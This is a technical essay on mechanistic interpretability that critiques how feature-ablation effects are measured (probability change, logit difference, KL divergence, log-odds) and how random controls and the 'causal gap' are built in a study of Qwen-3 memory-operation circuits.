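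The effect of amplification is especially hard to see in Δp when the starting probability is high. Above a starting probability of about 0.78, multiplying the feature by five changes the probability less than ablating it does, even though it changes the logit more. Someone who looked only at Δp on confident prompts might conclude that the model depends on the feature but that strengthening it does little.

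Most real interventions shift the other logits too. For small shifts, the rule becomes

Δp ≈ p · (s_target − average shift)

where the average runs over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A feature that raises every plausible answer equally therefore has no effect on Δp, while one that only lowers the target's rivals raises the target's probability.

### Ceilings and floors in published results

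A probability can't fall by more than its starting value or rise by more than its distance from 1, and the same limits apply to averages. Ablating the ten Write features in Qwen-3 4B gave a mean Δp of −0.695. The mean starting probability was therefore at least 0.695, and no amplification could have raised the mean by more than 0.305.

These limits make it hard to compare models. Ablating the Manage features gave a mean Δp of −0.425 at 4B and −0.066 at 14B, which suggests that the features matter much less in the larger model. But Mao and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities, which could reverse that conclusion. For example, if every 4B prompt started at 0.9 and every 14B prompt at 0.999, these changes would correspond to logit shifts of −2.3 and −4.3, so ablation would have the larger effect on the logit at 14B. These starting values are invented, but the larger model plausibly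 did start at higher probabilities.

The null results for the 0.6B model are ambiguous for the same reason. For Write, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from random features runs from −0.003 to 0.011. If the token's probability started at 0.5, a fall of 0.011 would require a logit shift of only 0.04, so the interval would rule out all but a tiny effect. At a starting probability of 0.98, the same fall would require a shift of 0.45, nearly half the toy feature's contribution. The small model's prompts were probably easy, so high starting probabilities are quite possible.

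One of the controls in Damianos and colleagues' study of a vision-language model has a similar problem. They used transcoders to find the parts of an image that contributed most to a word, removed those parts, and measured the changes in probability and entropy. When the question was unrelated to the image, such as "What is 20 + 30?", both changes were close to zero, which they take as evidence that their method doesn't assign importance to irrelevant images. But the model presumably gave its answer a probability close to 1, so neither measure would have changed much even if the removal had moved the logits somewhat.

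Rounding can make changes near a probability of 1 even harder to measure. Mao and colleagues ran their experiments in bfloat16, a compact number format that represents probabilities between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.004. Ablating the toy feature at a starting probability of 0.99 lowers the probability by 0.017, or about four steps. Converting the logits to a more precise format before applying softmax avoids rounding the probabilities this coarsely, but it does not undo rounding already present in the logits.

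### The case for logit difference

Zhang and Nanda (2023) make the standard argument against probability in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They then changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the answer, and ran the model on the altered sentence while restoring one attention head at a time to its original output. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

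They compared three measures of how far each head restored the original answer. One was the probability of "Mary", and another was the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

They rescaled this so that 0 is the altered run and 1 is full recovery. The third was KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from the original.

Earlier research had found two heads in this model that work against the right answer. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both, while probability detected only one. This is likely because "Mary" is already improbable on the altered sentence, so restoring a head that works against it can hardly lower its probability further. When Zhang and Nanda altered the sentence with random noise instead, all three measures detected both heads, so probability doesn't always miss such components.

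The change in probability can also understate the effect of a feature ablation, because the experiment starts from the undisturbed prompt, where an answer's probability may already be close to 1 and have little room to rise. Zeroing the feature that suppressed "Turkish" raised that answer's probability by about 0.05 from 0.349, but the same proportional change in odds would add only 0.002 to a probability of 0.99.

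*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a more general argument for logit difference. Most effects add up in the logits, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere. A plot of changes in probability across a model's components can therefore look much sharper than it should, with a few components appearing to account for the whole effect.

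A logit difference depends on which rival token is chosen, and it doesn't change when an ablation lowers both tokens' logits equally. Suppose a model gives "Mary" 80%, "John" 10% and all other tokens 10%, and ablating a feature for "the next word is a name" lowers only the two names' logits, each by 3. The logit difference between the names stays the same, but the probability of "Mary" falls to 28% and the total for the other tokens rises to 69%. Logit difference is therefore suitable for studying how the model chooses between the two names, but Δp is better for testing whether the output depends on the feature.

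### What the other measures miss

The simplest alternative is the target's own logit, which has no ceiling. But it can rise by the same amount as every other logit, without changing any token's probability. In their study of self-repair, McGrath and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. However, that average includes tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens, so an intervention that raises the logits of the target and its ten closest rivals by 2 raises the target's centered logit by almost 2, even though the target becomes no more likely relative to those rivals.

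Log-probability and KL divergence respond to the whole distribution, but neither escapes the ceiling. If only the target's logit changes, by s, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is

KL = ln(1 − p + p·e^s) − p·s

For the ablation of the toy feature, this gives:

| Starting probability | Δp | Change in log-probability | KL divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
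| 0.99 | −0.017 | −0.017 | 0.007 | −1.0 |
| 0.90 | −0.132 | −0.159 | 0.059 | −1.0 |
| 0.50 | −0.231 | −0.620 | 0.120 | −1.0 |
| 0.10 | −0.061 | −0.935 | 0.035 | −1.0 |

*Learning to Infer* (2026) proves that if no logit moves by more than c, the KL divergence is at most e^(2c) times (1 − the top token's original probability). When that probability is close to 1, the divergence therefore stays small even if many logits move. KL divergence also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a feature that supports the target from one that suppresses it. It is still useful for screening. Deng and colleagues used it to rank groups of features by the effect of ablating them, and typically found two or three groups that stood out from the rest.

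The last column shows the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which compare the target with all other tokens combined. The change in log-odds exactly equals the toy feature's logit effect, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose a rival token. Tiny errors in a probability near 1 become large errors in the log-odds, so the experimenter should compute the log-odds from the logits.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, whichever tokens are at the top. A model that changes from 90% "Austin" and 10% "Sacramento" to the reverse has the same entropy as before. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a related measure, Δ Token Confidence. They amplify one sparse-autoencoder feature and record the change in

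C_k = −(1/k) · (sum of the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens)

The k tokens can differ before and after the intervention, so this measure also misses substitutions. In the "love" example, C_5 falls only from 2.35 to 2.28, even though the model switches from Spanish to English.

Wang and colleagues describe a lower C_k as higher confidence, but this is only guaranteed when k is 1. With k = 2, a model that gives its top tokens 98% and 1% has a C_2 of 2.31, while one that gives them 50% and 49% has a C_2 of 0.70, so the more confident model has the higher value. This doesn't affect how Wang and colleagues select features, because they rank features by the absolute size of the change.

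Selecting features by Δ Token Confidence seems to find ones that can steer a model's writing. Wang and colleagues scored steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed instructions and stayed fluent. Features chosen this way averaged 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289 in three models, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for an earlier selection method. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52%, but these scores imply about 30%, so it presumably uses a different kind of average. Wang and colleagues also kept the best-performing subset of features for each dictionary, which probably inflates the result. A feature that strongly affects confidence may be a good candidate for steering without being responsible for any particular answer.

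Finally, an experimenter can count how often the top token changes. This is the closest measure to what a user sees when the model always outputs its top token, but it ignores every change that doesn't alter the ranking. Mao and colleagues report it alongside probability in an experiment that copied the activations of ten late-layer hub features from one prompt into an unrelated one:

| Model and prompts | Top token changed | Mean Δp of the original top token |
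|---|---|---|
| 8B, Read into Read | 110 of 200 | −0.47 |
| 8B, Write into Read | 20 of 200 | −0.18 |
| 8B, Read into Write | 185 of 200 | −0.72 |
| 14B, Read into Read | 10 of 200 | −0.01 |

In the second row, the count of changed top tokens misses much of the effect. A mean fall of 0.18 over 200 prompts adds up to 36. The 20 prompts whose top token changed can account for at most 20 of that, so the other 180 lost at least about 0.09 on average without any change in the answer. In the last row, ten answers changed while the average probability hardly did. The model probably gave the top two tokens similar probabilities on those prompts, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. Neither column shows that the new top token was never the answer from the other prompt.

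### What recent studies use

Logit difference is still common. *Conversations* (2025) subtracts the logit of a prominent undesired token from that of the desired one, and uses gradients of this difference to estimate the effect of patching. The choice of measure matters even more when effects are estimated from gradients than when they are measured directly. The gradient of a token's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), so ranking features by their effect on probability would give almost no weight to prompts where the model is nearly certain.

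*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses the rescaled version of logit difference and drops pairs of prompts whose original logit differences are too close. On one task this left 229 of 256 pairs. The rescaling divides by the gap between the two prompts' original logit differences, so if the gap is 0.1, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.3 gets a score of 3, which is three times full recovery.

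For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) combines two measures. It checks whether patching makes the correct option rank first, and it subtracts the average logit change across all four options from the change in the correct option's logit. The second measure can detect effects that the correct option's logit alone would miss. If patching leaves that logit unchanged and lowers the other three by 1 each, the average change is −0.75, so the correct option scores +0.75.

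*reward-lens* (2026) applies patching to reward models, which rate a reply with a single number instead of predicting a token. The effect is the change in that number, which doesn't pass through a softmax and has no upper limit.

*Beyond Patching* reports a difference in probability as well as the difference in logits, arguing that logits can mislead when other tokens take up much of the probability, and that a measure between −1 and 1 is easier to compare across prompts.

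Mao and colleagues also switch measures to test whether a model follows a stored memory or its own knowledge when the two conflict. They use the log-probability of the memory's answer minus that of the other answer. For single-token answers, this equals the logit difference because the softmax denominator cancels. In the 14B model, pushing the hub features away from the direction associated with having a memory in the prompt lowered this difference by 0.84, which cuts the odds of the memory's answer over the other to 43% of their previous value.

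| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Δp | A change in how often the model would produce the target | Logit shifts near 0 or 1 |
| Target's logit | A feature's contribution, at any level of confidence | Equal shifts in rival tokens |
| Logit difference | A shift between two chosen answers | Both answers losing to a third |
| Log-probability | Proportional changes, even in unlikely tokens | Logit shifts near probability 1 |
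| KL divergence | Any change in the distribution | The direction of the change, and shifts on confident prompts |
| Entropy and token confidence | A change in certainty | One answer replacing another |
| Top-token change | A new answer | Shifts that leave the ranking intact |

### When probability is the better choice

Probability is easy to interpret. In the Dallas example, the probability of "Austin" fell by 0.354, so a model sampling its next token at the standard setting would produce "Austin" about 35 fewer times per 100 attempts. A logit shift is harder to interpret because its effect on behavior depends on the starting probability. Lowering a logit by 5 can nearly eliminate a likely answer, or it can make an already unlikely answer even less likely.

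Probability also suits open-ended tasks. An experimenter can easily define a logit difference for Manage, which has three alternatives to the chosen operation, but a Write reply could continue in hundreds of ways, with no obvious alternative to compare against. Δp is also bounded, which limits how far a single prompt can move an average. If one prompt in ten shifts by −20 logits and the others don't change, the mean logit shift is −2, which suggests a large and general effect. The mean Δp in that case can't be below −0.1.

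The ceiling doesn't distort the ranking of interventions on the same prompt. Each starts from the same probability, so the one with the largest fall in log-odds also has the largest fall in probability. Mao and colleagues use such a comparison to diagnose failures in mem0. They take a wrong answer, ablate 30 features for each of the three operations in turn, and attribute the failure to the operation whose ablation lowers the answer's probability most. This identified the faulty operation in 76.2% of 193 failures in the 8B model. The ceiling can still distort their comparisons between models, because the starting probabilities can differ.

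### Averaging over prompts

A mean Δp can be close to zero because an intervention does nothing or because its effects cancel. If ablating a feature lowers the target's probability by 0.3 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.3 on the other half, the mean is zero. Reporting the mean absolute change, or plotting Δp for every prompt, would distinguish the two cases.

The null result for Write at 0.6B probably isn't due to large effects in opposite directions cancelling out, since those would have produced a much wider confidence interval. The interval is 0.014 wide, which with 60 prompts implies that the measured difference had a standard deviation across prompts of only about 0.03. At 4B, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.37, so ablation must have affected some prompts far more than others.

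Averaging also gives little weight to prompts where the token's probability starts near 1. If ablation lowers the logit by 3 on a prompt that starts at 0.99, Δp is −0.16. If it lowers the logit by 1 on a prompt that starts at 0.5, Δp is −0.23. The second prompt counts for more in the average, although the feature contributed three times as much to the logit on the first. The mean Δp therefore mostly reflects prompts with intermediate starting probabilities, and it understates the importance of a feature that matters most when the probability is already high.

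Publishing the token probability before and after the intervention for each prompt would largely solve this problem. Readers could then calculate the change in log-odds and check whether Δp is small because the feature has a weak effect or because the probability was already close to 0 or 1.

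## Random controls and the causal gap

Ablating ten features can lower the target token's probability even if they have nothing to do with the target. The target is the model's top prediction, so its probability is often high and has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose ablating unrelated features is equally likely to raise or lower the target's logit by 1. From a starting value of 0.9, the probability either rises to 0.961 or falls to 0.768, so it falls by 0.036 on average.

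Researchers therefore repeat the intervention on features they have no reason to think are important. Mao and colleagues draw ten random features from those active in the same layers and at the same token position as the circuit features, excluding the circuit features. They average the results over five different sets drawn this way. The random features must be active because most of the 163,840 features in a layer are inactive on any given prompt, and ablating those would change nothing. The layers and position must match because they determine how much later computation an edit can affect.

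The causal gap is the difference between the two average effects, without its sign:

causal gap = |mean Δp for circuit features − mean Δp for random controls|

These are the results for zero ablation of ten features, with 60 held-out prompts in each row:

| Model | Operation | Circuit Δp | Control Δp | Causal gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Write | +.008 | +.004 | .004 | −.003 to .011 |
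| 0.6B | Manage | −.209 | +.050 | .259 | .198 to .321 |
| 0.6B | Read | +.014 | +.002 | .012 | −.005 to .029 |
| 4B | Write | −.695 | +.002 | .697 | .601 to .789 |
| 4B | Manage | −.425 | −.008 | .417 | .341 to .492 |
| 4B | Read | −.368 | +.006 | .374 | .264 to .484 |
| 8B | Write | not reported | not reported | .224 | .131 to .318 |
| 8B | Manage | not reported | not reported | .172 | .108 to .237 |
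| 8B | Read | −.150 | −.008 | .142 | .085 to .200 |
| 14B | Write | −.367 | −.016 | .351 | .271 to .432 |
| 14B | Manage | −.066 | −.018 | .048 | .021 to .075 |
| 14B | Read | −.147 | −.001 | .146 | .094 to .198 |

Mao and colleagues claim "control before content" because only Manage has a detectable gap at 0.6B, while Write and Read have one from 4B upward. They found the same order with A-MEM's prompts. The Write gap rises from .224 at 8B to .351 at 14B, which contradicts their description of a gradual decline after a peak at 4B as the computation spreads over more features. The Manage gap does fall steadily from 4B to 14B, although differences in starting probability could account for some of that.

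### Separating the circuit's effect from the controls'

The Manage result at 0.6B is crucial to the "control before content" claim. Ablating the circuit features lowered the target's probability by .209, and ablating random features as a control raised it by .050, so about a fifth of the gap between the two effects comes from the control. In the other rows that report both effects, the controls changed the probability by at most .018.

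Including the .050 rise is reasonable if ablating any ten features in those layers tends to raise the probability by that much. Ablating the circuit features would then have offset this rise as well as causing the .209 fall, so .259 would be the right estimate of their specific effect. But the general effect of a disturbance probably depends on its size and direction, so it may differ for the circuit features. The .209 fall doesn't depend on this assumption and is still large.

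Mao and colleagues also write the gap as |circuit Δp| − |control Δp|. That formula would give .159 for Manage at 0.6B, so their published figure must come from the absolute difference. The two formulas give nearly the same results in the other rows, where the controls had little effect.

Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect, so a gap of .3 could mean that the output depends on the features or that the features were suppressing it. At 0.6B, the small Write gap arises because ablating the circuit features raised the target's probability slightly more than ablating the controls did, whereas ablating features that support the output should lower it.

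An absolute value also tends to be positive when there is no real difference. The interval for Write at 0.6B implies a standard error of about .0036, so chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about .003, compared with the published gap of .004. Two of the intervals extend below zero, which is impossible for an absolute value, so Mao and colleagues presumably calculated them from the signed difference. Publishing the signed difference would be simpler and more informative.

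The intervals come from resampling the 60 prompts, so they don't measure how much the result depends on which control features were drawn. If the ten circuit features were no more important than any other ten, they would still have the largest effect of the six sets one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 control sets. Having only five control sets hardly matters for Write at 4B, where the circuit's effect is −.695 and the controls' is +.002, but it could matter for Manage at 14B, where the effects are −.066 and −.018.

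The controls may also contain features that help produce the output, which would make the gap too small. Mao and colleagues exclude only the ten features they are testing, but each circuit has 50 to 200 recurrent features. In the 8B model, ablating more of the Write features had a larger effect, so at least some features outside the top ten are relevant.

### Matching the size of the features

A more serious problem is that the controls match the circuit features in layer and position but not in the size of the ablation patch, which could make the gap too large. The size of a patch is the feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector. Attribution graphs tend to select strongly active features, while a random draw from all active features probably returns much weaker ones.

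Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this distribution in transcoders for CLIP, an image model, in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. About 95% of features were inactive on any one image. Most of the others were weakly active, and a few had much larger activations. If the Qwen-3 transcoders are similar, most random controls are small.

A difference in size could create a causal gap by itself. Suppose the circuit features are ten times as large as the controls, but neither group has anything to do with the target. Ablating the circuit features shifts the target's logit by 3, up or down at random, while ablating the controls shifts it by 0.3. These are the average results from a starting probability of 0.9:

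| Features ablated | Logit shift | Probability if it rises | Probability if it falls | Mean Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | ±3 | .995 | .309 | −.248 |
| Controls | ±0.3 | .924 | .870 | −.003 |

The gap is .245, which is larger than the one reported for Write in the 8B model. The real circuit features are unlikely to be this irrelevant, since they were selected from the graphs for their computed influence on likely next tokens. But the causal test is supposed to check the graphs independently, and it can't do that if large, irrelevant features could also pass.

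The same uncertainty affects a comparison within a single layer. In the 8B model, ablating the layer 34 hub lowered the Read target's probability about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature from that layer. We can't tell how much of that ratio is due to what the hub represents and how much to its size.

A better control would match each circuit feature with an active feature outside the circuit, at the same layer and position, whose patch has nearly the same length on that prompt. The experimenter would ablate ten of these matched features together, measure the effect on the same target token, and repeat this with many sets. If no other feature is large enough, they could subtract a random vector of the right length instead. This is a weaker control, because a random vector probably overlaps little with the directions that later layers use. Mao and colleagues already compute every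 activation they would need, so the control would add little work.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on features in Gemma-2 2B that are tied to a single token. The researchers identified these features from the direction of their decoder vectors. They compared each one with five random features of similar magnitude from the same dictionary, at the same positions and with the same target token. The single-token features did more damage to the target's logit, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.56 to 0.70. This statistic is 0 if neither group tends to do more damage and 1 if the single-token feature does more in every pair.

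The advantage remained among the quarter of features with the smallest activations (0.27 to 0.43) and was greatest among the quarter with the largest (0.69 to 0.83). So activation size alone does not explain these features' effects. Mao and colleagues' circuit features might well pass the same test, but the current controls can't show that.

### Controls that match only the number of features

Ding and colleagues used a weaker control in their causal test of how image models recognize abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. They added random noise to the features on the strongest paths through the circuit, then measured the change in the correct label's negative log-probability. For the control, they added noise in the same way to the same number of features outside the circuit, on the same image.

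At the highest noise level, disturbing the circuit features raised the label's negative log-probability by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit was disturbed. This reduces the label's probability by a factor of about 4 to 30. The control raised the negative log-probability by at most 0.0058, which lowers the probability by at most about 0.6%.

The contrast is much greater than in the Qwen-3 experiments, but Ding and colleagues don't report matching the controls by layer or activation. If they drew the controls from all the features outside the circuit, about 95% of them were inactive. They added noise to each feature's contribution to the MLP's output, and these contributions are summed, so noise of a fixed size would have the same effect whichever feature in a layer received it. Since adding noise to the controls had almost no effect, the noise was probably proportional to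 each feature's contribution, so inactive controls would have received none. The comparison may show little more than that disturbing active features does more damage than disturbing inactive ones.

Inactive features also affect how to interpret the recovery experiment by Ding and colleagues. They kept the circuit, ablated all the other features, and then restored them in order of activation. The logit returned to 98% of its original value once they had restored 4% of the features outside the circuit, which they call a small complement. But if only 5% of features are active on an image, 4% is most of the active ones.

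Their control for this experiment is more convincing. They replaced the circuit with a random one with the same number of features in each layer, and the logit stayed below a quarter of its original value when they restored the same 4%. Restoring more features outside the real circuit didn't help. The circuit averages only 162 features per image, so the logit seems to depend on some of them even when most other active features are present. Still, they didn't match the random circuit for activation, and the real one may contain many of the largest features.

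Mao and colleagues' experiment that copied hub activations from one prompt to another has a similar problem. They chose controls by adding an offset to the hub features' index numbers within the same layers, and copying these controls changed nothing. Index numbers have no meaning, so features chosen this way are probably inactive on both prompts, in which case copying them only replaces a zero with a zero.

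### How the gap depends on the transcoder

The size of the gap also depends on which transcoder the experimenter uses. These are the full results of the transcoder swap that Mao and colleagues ran on Gemma-3 4B:

| Transcoder | Write gap | Manage gap | Read gap | Overlap of Write and Read features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer active features | .29 | .41 | .33 | .277 |
| More active features | .20 | .34 | .22 | .15 |

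The gaps fell by 31%, 17% and 33%, although the model was the same. The order of the three operations didn't change, and the late-layer hub stayed at layer 31. Mao and colleagues conclude that gap sizes depend on the transcoder but that the hub's location and the circuits' general structure are stable. They say their claims about model size rely only on the stable properties, but their claim that Write spreads over more features in larger models relies partly on the size of Write's gap.

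Among the Qwen-3 models, 0.6B and 14B have the sparser transcoders. If sparser transcoders increase the gap as they did in Gemma, the contrast between 0.6B and 4B is stronger, because Write and Read had no detectable gap at 0.6B even with the more favorable transcoder. In that case, the transcoder also probably isn't the reason Manage's gap is so small at 14B.

The difference in Write between 8B and 14B is less certain. Dividing the 8B gap of .224 by the ratio from Gemma (.20/.29) gives .325, which is well inside the 14B interval, so the transcoder could explain most of the difference. This correction is rough because it applies one model's ratio to another.

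The Gemma-3 results also show why gaps should be reported with intervals. In the 1B model, Manage had a gap of .27, while Write and Read had gaps of .06 and .05. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that the circuits emerge in the same order as in Qwen-3, with Write and Read becoming detectable only at 4B. Yet they count Manage as causal in Qwen-3 14B with a gap of .048, because its interval excludes zero. Without intervals for Gemma-3 1B, we can't tell whether its Write and Read circuits are undetectable or just weak.

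Transcoders can also differ because of their random starting weights. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test for this with image data. The researchers train two dictionaries from different seeds, pair their features by the similarity of their decoder vectors, and ablate each member of a pair. A pair passes if the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. This means the second effect must be between 0.5 and 1.5 times as large as the first, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. They also test replacements made of several features, in case the second dictionary has split the original feature.

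Applying this test to the ten circuit features would show whether their effect depends on one training run of the transcoder. If the matched features in a retrained transcoder produced a similar gap, we could be more confident that the gap reflects something about the model.

### Using the largest drop to locate a failure

Mao and colleagues also use Δp to find which operation caused a wrong answer. They ablate a bank of 30 features for each operation and attribute the error to the operation whose bank causes the largest drop. They chose these banks to distinguish the operations from each other, so the banks differ from the ten-feature circuits in the causal test. They tested the method with Qwen-3 8B on 193 failures from 500 benchmark questions, where a failure is an answer from mem0 that had little word overlap with the correct one.

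The three drops are comparable because they share a prompt and a target token, so the starting probability and the prompt's general sensitivity affect all of them. If one prompt gives drops of .30, .20 and .10 and a less sensitive prompt gives .03, .02 and .01, the banks rank in the same order and the diagnosis is the same. Ranking the banks on a prompt therefore doesn't require a random control, although a bank of larger features would still have an advantage.

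| Actual fault | Diagnosed as Write | Diagnosed as Manage | Diagnosed as Read | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write (76) | 59 | 8 | 9 | 77.6% |
| Manage (38) | 3 | 29 | 6 | 76.3% |
| Read (79) | 5 | 15 | 59 | 74.7% |

The method was right in 147 of 193 cases, or 76.2%. Each bank won on about three-quarters of its own failures. Differences in feature size can't explain this, because a bank with simply larger features would win regardless of the fault. The method does choose Manage too often, though, and 23 of its 52 Manage diagnoses were wrong. The proposed remedy for a Manage fault is to discard the latest update or deletion, so a wrong diagnosis could undo a correct change to the memory.

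The best of the four alternatives that Mao and colleagues tried, a classifier trained on data from the memory system, scored 63.4%. Blaming the operation with the most uncertain output scored 51.5%, and a set of rules applied to the answer's text scored 45.4%. With 193 failures, the ablation method's score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so its 13-point lead over the classifier is unlikely to be due to chance.

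The reported score of 51.0% for always guessing the most common fault doesn't match the class counts. Read is the most common fault, with 79 of 193 cases, so the score should be 40.9%. The reported figure equals 79/155, the share if the 38 Manage failures are left out. Correcting it would make the ablation method look better by comparison.

The 76.2% is also the method's highest reported score. The method scored 57.1% with the 4B model and 70.4% with the 14B, and it scored 68.3% and 72.5% on two other benchmarks. Changing how many stored facts the system retrieved for Manage or Read gave scores between 65.4% and 75.2%. All of these scores are well above 40.9%, but a user with a different setup would probably get about 70%.

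What the method can detect depends on which prompt it uses. Mao and colleagues call this prompt "the failure instance" without specifying which operation it comes from. If it is always the final Read prompt, the method can detect an earlier mistake from its effect on the answer, which would be useful and rather surprising. If it is the prompt of the operation that failed, the Write bank might be selected for Write failures just because Write features are most active on Write prompts. The experimenter would also have to know which operation had failed before choosing the prompt. Running the method on successful cases would help distinguish these possibilities. If it selected the Write bank just as reliably when the Write operation had succeeded, it would be identifying the type of prompt rather than the fault.

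## When ablation and amplification are applied to the same features

Ablating and amplifying the same features on the same prompt gives the target's probability with the features at zero, at normal strength and at, say, five times normal strength. If the target's logit responded linearly and nothing else changed, amplification would be redundant, because its effect on the logit would always be −4 times the effect of ablation. The toy feature behaves this way, with −1.0 for ablation and +4.0 for amplification. Real features often don't, and the signs of the two effects are a first clue to how these features differ from the toy one.

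| Ablation | Amplification | Simplest reading | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the target | Raises it | The features support the target, and strengthening them helps more | The curve rises and falls between the tested strengths |
| Lowers it | Lowers it | The features support the target at normal strength but work against it when much stronger | Amplification disrupts the model in general |
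| Raises it | Lowers it | The features suppress the target | The features interfere slightly, and amplification disrupts the model in general |
| Raises it | Raises it | The features suppress the target at normal strength but trigger something that supports it when stronger | The average mixes prompts that respond differently |

If ablation has almost no effect on the target token's probability but amplification raises it, the features may be redundant or too weak to matter on that prompt. If ablation lowers the probability but amplification barely changes it, the probability may already have been close to 1.

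### Read in Qwen-3 8B

For the Read operation in Qwen-3 8B, Mao and colleagues report a mean Δp of −.150 when they zero the ten circuit features and −.722 when they multiply them by five. Both interventions lower the target's probability, but amplification lowers it almost five times as much as ablation.

The mean probability must have been at least .722 at the start, at least .572 after ablation, and at most .278 after amplification. The model can usually predict the token without these ten features, but not when they are multiplied by five.

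Ablation and amplification probably both lowered the target's probability on some of the same prompts. The alternative is that the features support the target on some prompts and suppress it on others, so that no single prompt has both effects. Amplification lowered the probability by a mean of .722 over 60 prompts, so it must have lowered it on at least 44 of them. If ablation lowered it only on the other 16, the mean fall on those must have been more than .56. This is possible, but it would be a strange split, and results for each prompt would show whether it occurred.

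A small change to the toy feature produces the same signs. Suppose it still adds 0.5 to the target's logit per unit of activation, but also drives a later feature that switches on when z exceeds 3 and subtracts 1 per unit. The total contribution is

0.5z − max(0, z − 3)

Starting from a probability of .9 at z = 2, different scaling factors give these results:

| Scaling factor | Activation z | Contribution to the logit | Target's probability |
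|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | .77 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | .90 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | .94 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | .90 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | .77 |
| 5 | 10 | −2.0 | .31 |

Ablating the feature lowers the token's probability by .13, and amplifying it by a factor of 5 lowers the probability by .59. The conclusion about amplification depends on the factor chosen, since a factor of 1.5 raises the probability and a factor of 2 has no effect.

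This mechanism is possible, but nobody has shown that it operates in Qwen-3 8B. Ablation and amplification can also both lower the target's probability without any threshold, because softmax makes tokens compete. Suppose the target starts at 90%, one rival at 5% and all other tokens together at 5%, and the feature adds 0.5 per unit to the target's logit but 0.8 to the rival's. Ablation lowers the target to 85%. Amplification lowers it to 62%, because the rival's logit rises more than the target's. A feature that promotes words from the retrieved memories in general, rather than the correct one, could behave like this. The two explanations predict different replacements for the lost answer, so publishing the tokens that gained probability under amplification would help distinguish them.

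A third possible explanation is that activations far outside their usual range disrupt the model generally. Multiplying random features by five would test this. Mao and colleagues describe such a control in their method but don't report its result alongside the −.722. Hanna and Ameisen ran one on the same family of models, using their grammar tasks, and found that multiplying random active features by five had little effect. This suggests that multiplying by five isn't destructive in itself, although random features are probably much weaker than the ones in a circuit.

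Experimenters can also separate the routes by choosing where to apply a boost. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, a 2024 study of attention heads, distinguishes global interventions, which change a signal where one head writes it and so affect every later component that reads it, from local ones, which change the signal only where one chosen later head reads it. For the toy feature, boosting only the direct route would raise the logit by 4 and boosting only the later feature's input would lower it by 7, whereas boosting both would show only the net change of −3.

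### Pushing the hub features in both directions

Mao and colleagues measured more of the curve in a test of whether a model follows a stored memory or its own knowledge. They used 200 general-knowledge questions, each with a wrong answer in the memory, and shifted the hub features' activations by β times the difference between prompts with and without a memory. A positive β should make the model rely more on the memory. The table shows how much this changed the log-probability of the memory's answer minus that of the model's own answer.

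| β | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.53 | −0.85 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −0.41 | −0.53 | −0.43 |
| −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| +1 | −0.42 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| +2 | −1.39 | −0.09 | +0.40 |

Only the 14B model behaves at every strength as the label "memory direction" suggests. In the 8B model, a small positive β makes the memory's answer more likely, but a large one makes it slightly less likely, so someone who tested only β = ±2 would have put this model in the "both lower" row.

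The 4B results are nearly symmetrical. Doubling the push in either direction multiplies the harm by between 3.3 and 5. Near the top of a smooth peak, the harm grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance should multiply it by four. The 4B model's normal activations therefore seem to sit close to a peak. Because the direction of the push hardly matters in this model, it would be misleading to describe the features as supporting or opposing the memory's answer.

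However, the paper is inconsistent about the 8B model. It later reports a change of −2.30 for β = +1 on memory prompts and calls the intervention dampening. The prompts may have differed, or one of the signs may be reversed.

### The sweep in the full memory system

The collapse of the 8B model's fact recall under ablation is one result of a wider sweep. Mao and colleagues also multiplied the same large set of Write and Read features by factors from 2 to 10 inside the full mem0 pipeline. Fact recall responded as follows, with a factor of 1 standing for the unedited system:

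| Scaling factor | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .536 | .794 | .240 | .968 |
| 1 | .540 | .838 | .900 | .922 |
| 2 | .532 | .838 | .922 | .922 |
| 3 | .518 | .744 | .928 | .918 |
| 5 | .218 | .218 | .932 | .794 |
| 10 | .546 | .866 | .918 | .964 |

The accuracy of the final answers moved less:

| Scaling factor | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .336 | .534 | .428 | .598 |
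| 1 | .340 | .562 | .574 | .586 |
| 2 | .334 | .550 | .582 | .582 |
| 3 | .312 | .554 | .584 | .582 |
| 5 | .262 | .332 | .598 | .534 |
| 10 | .312 | .582 | .562 | .558 |

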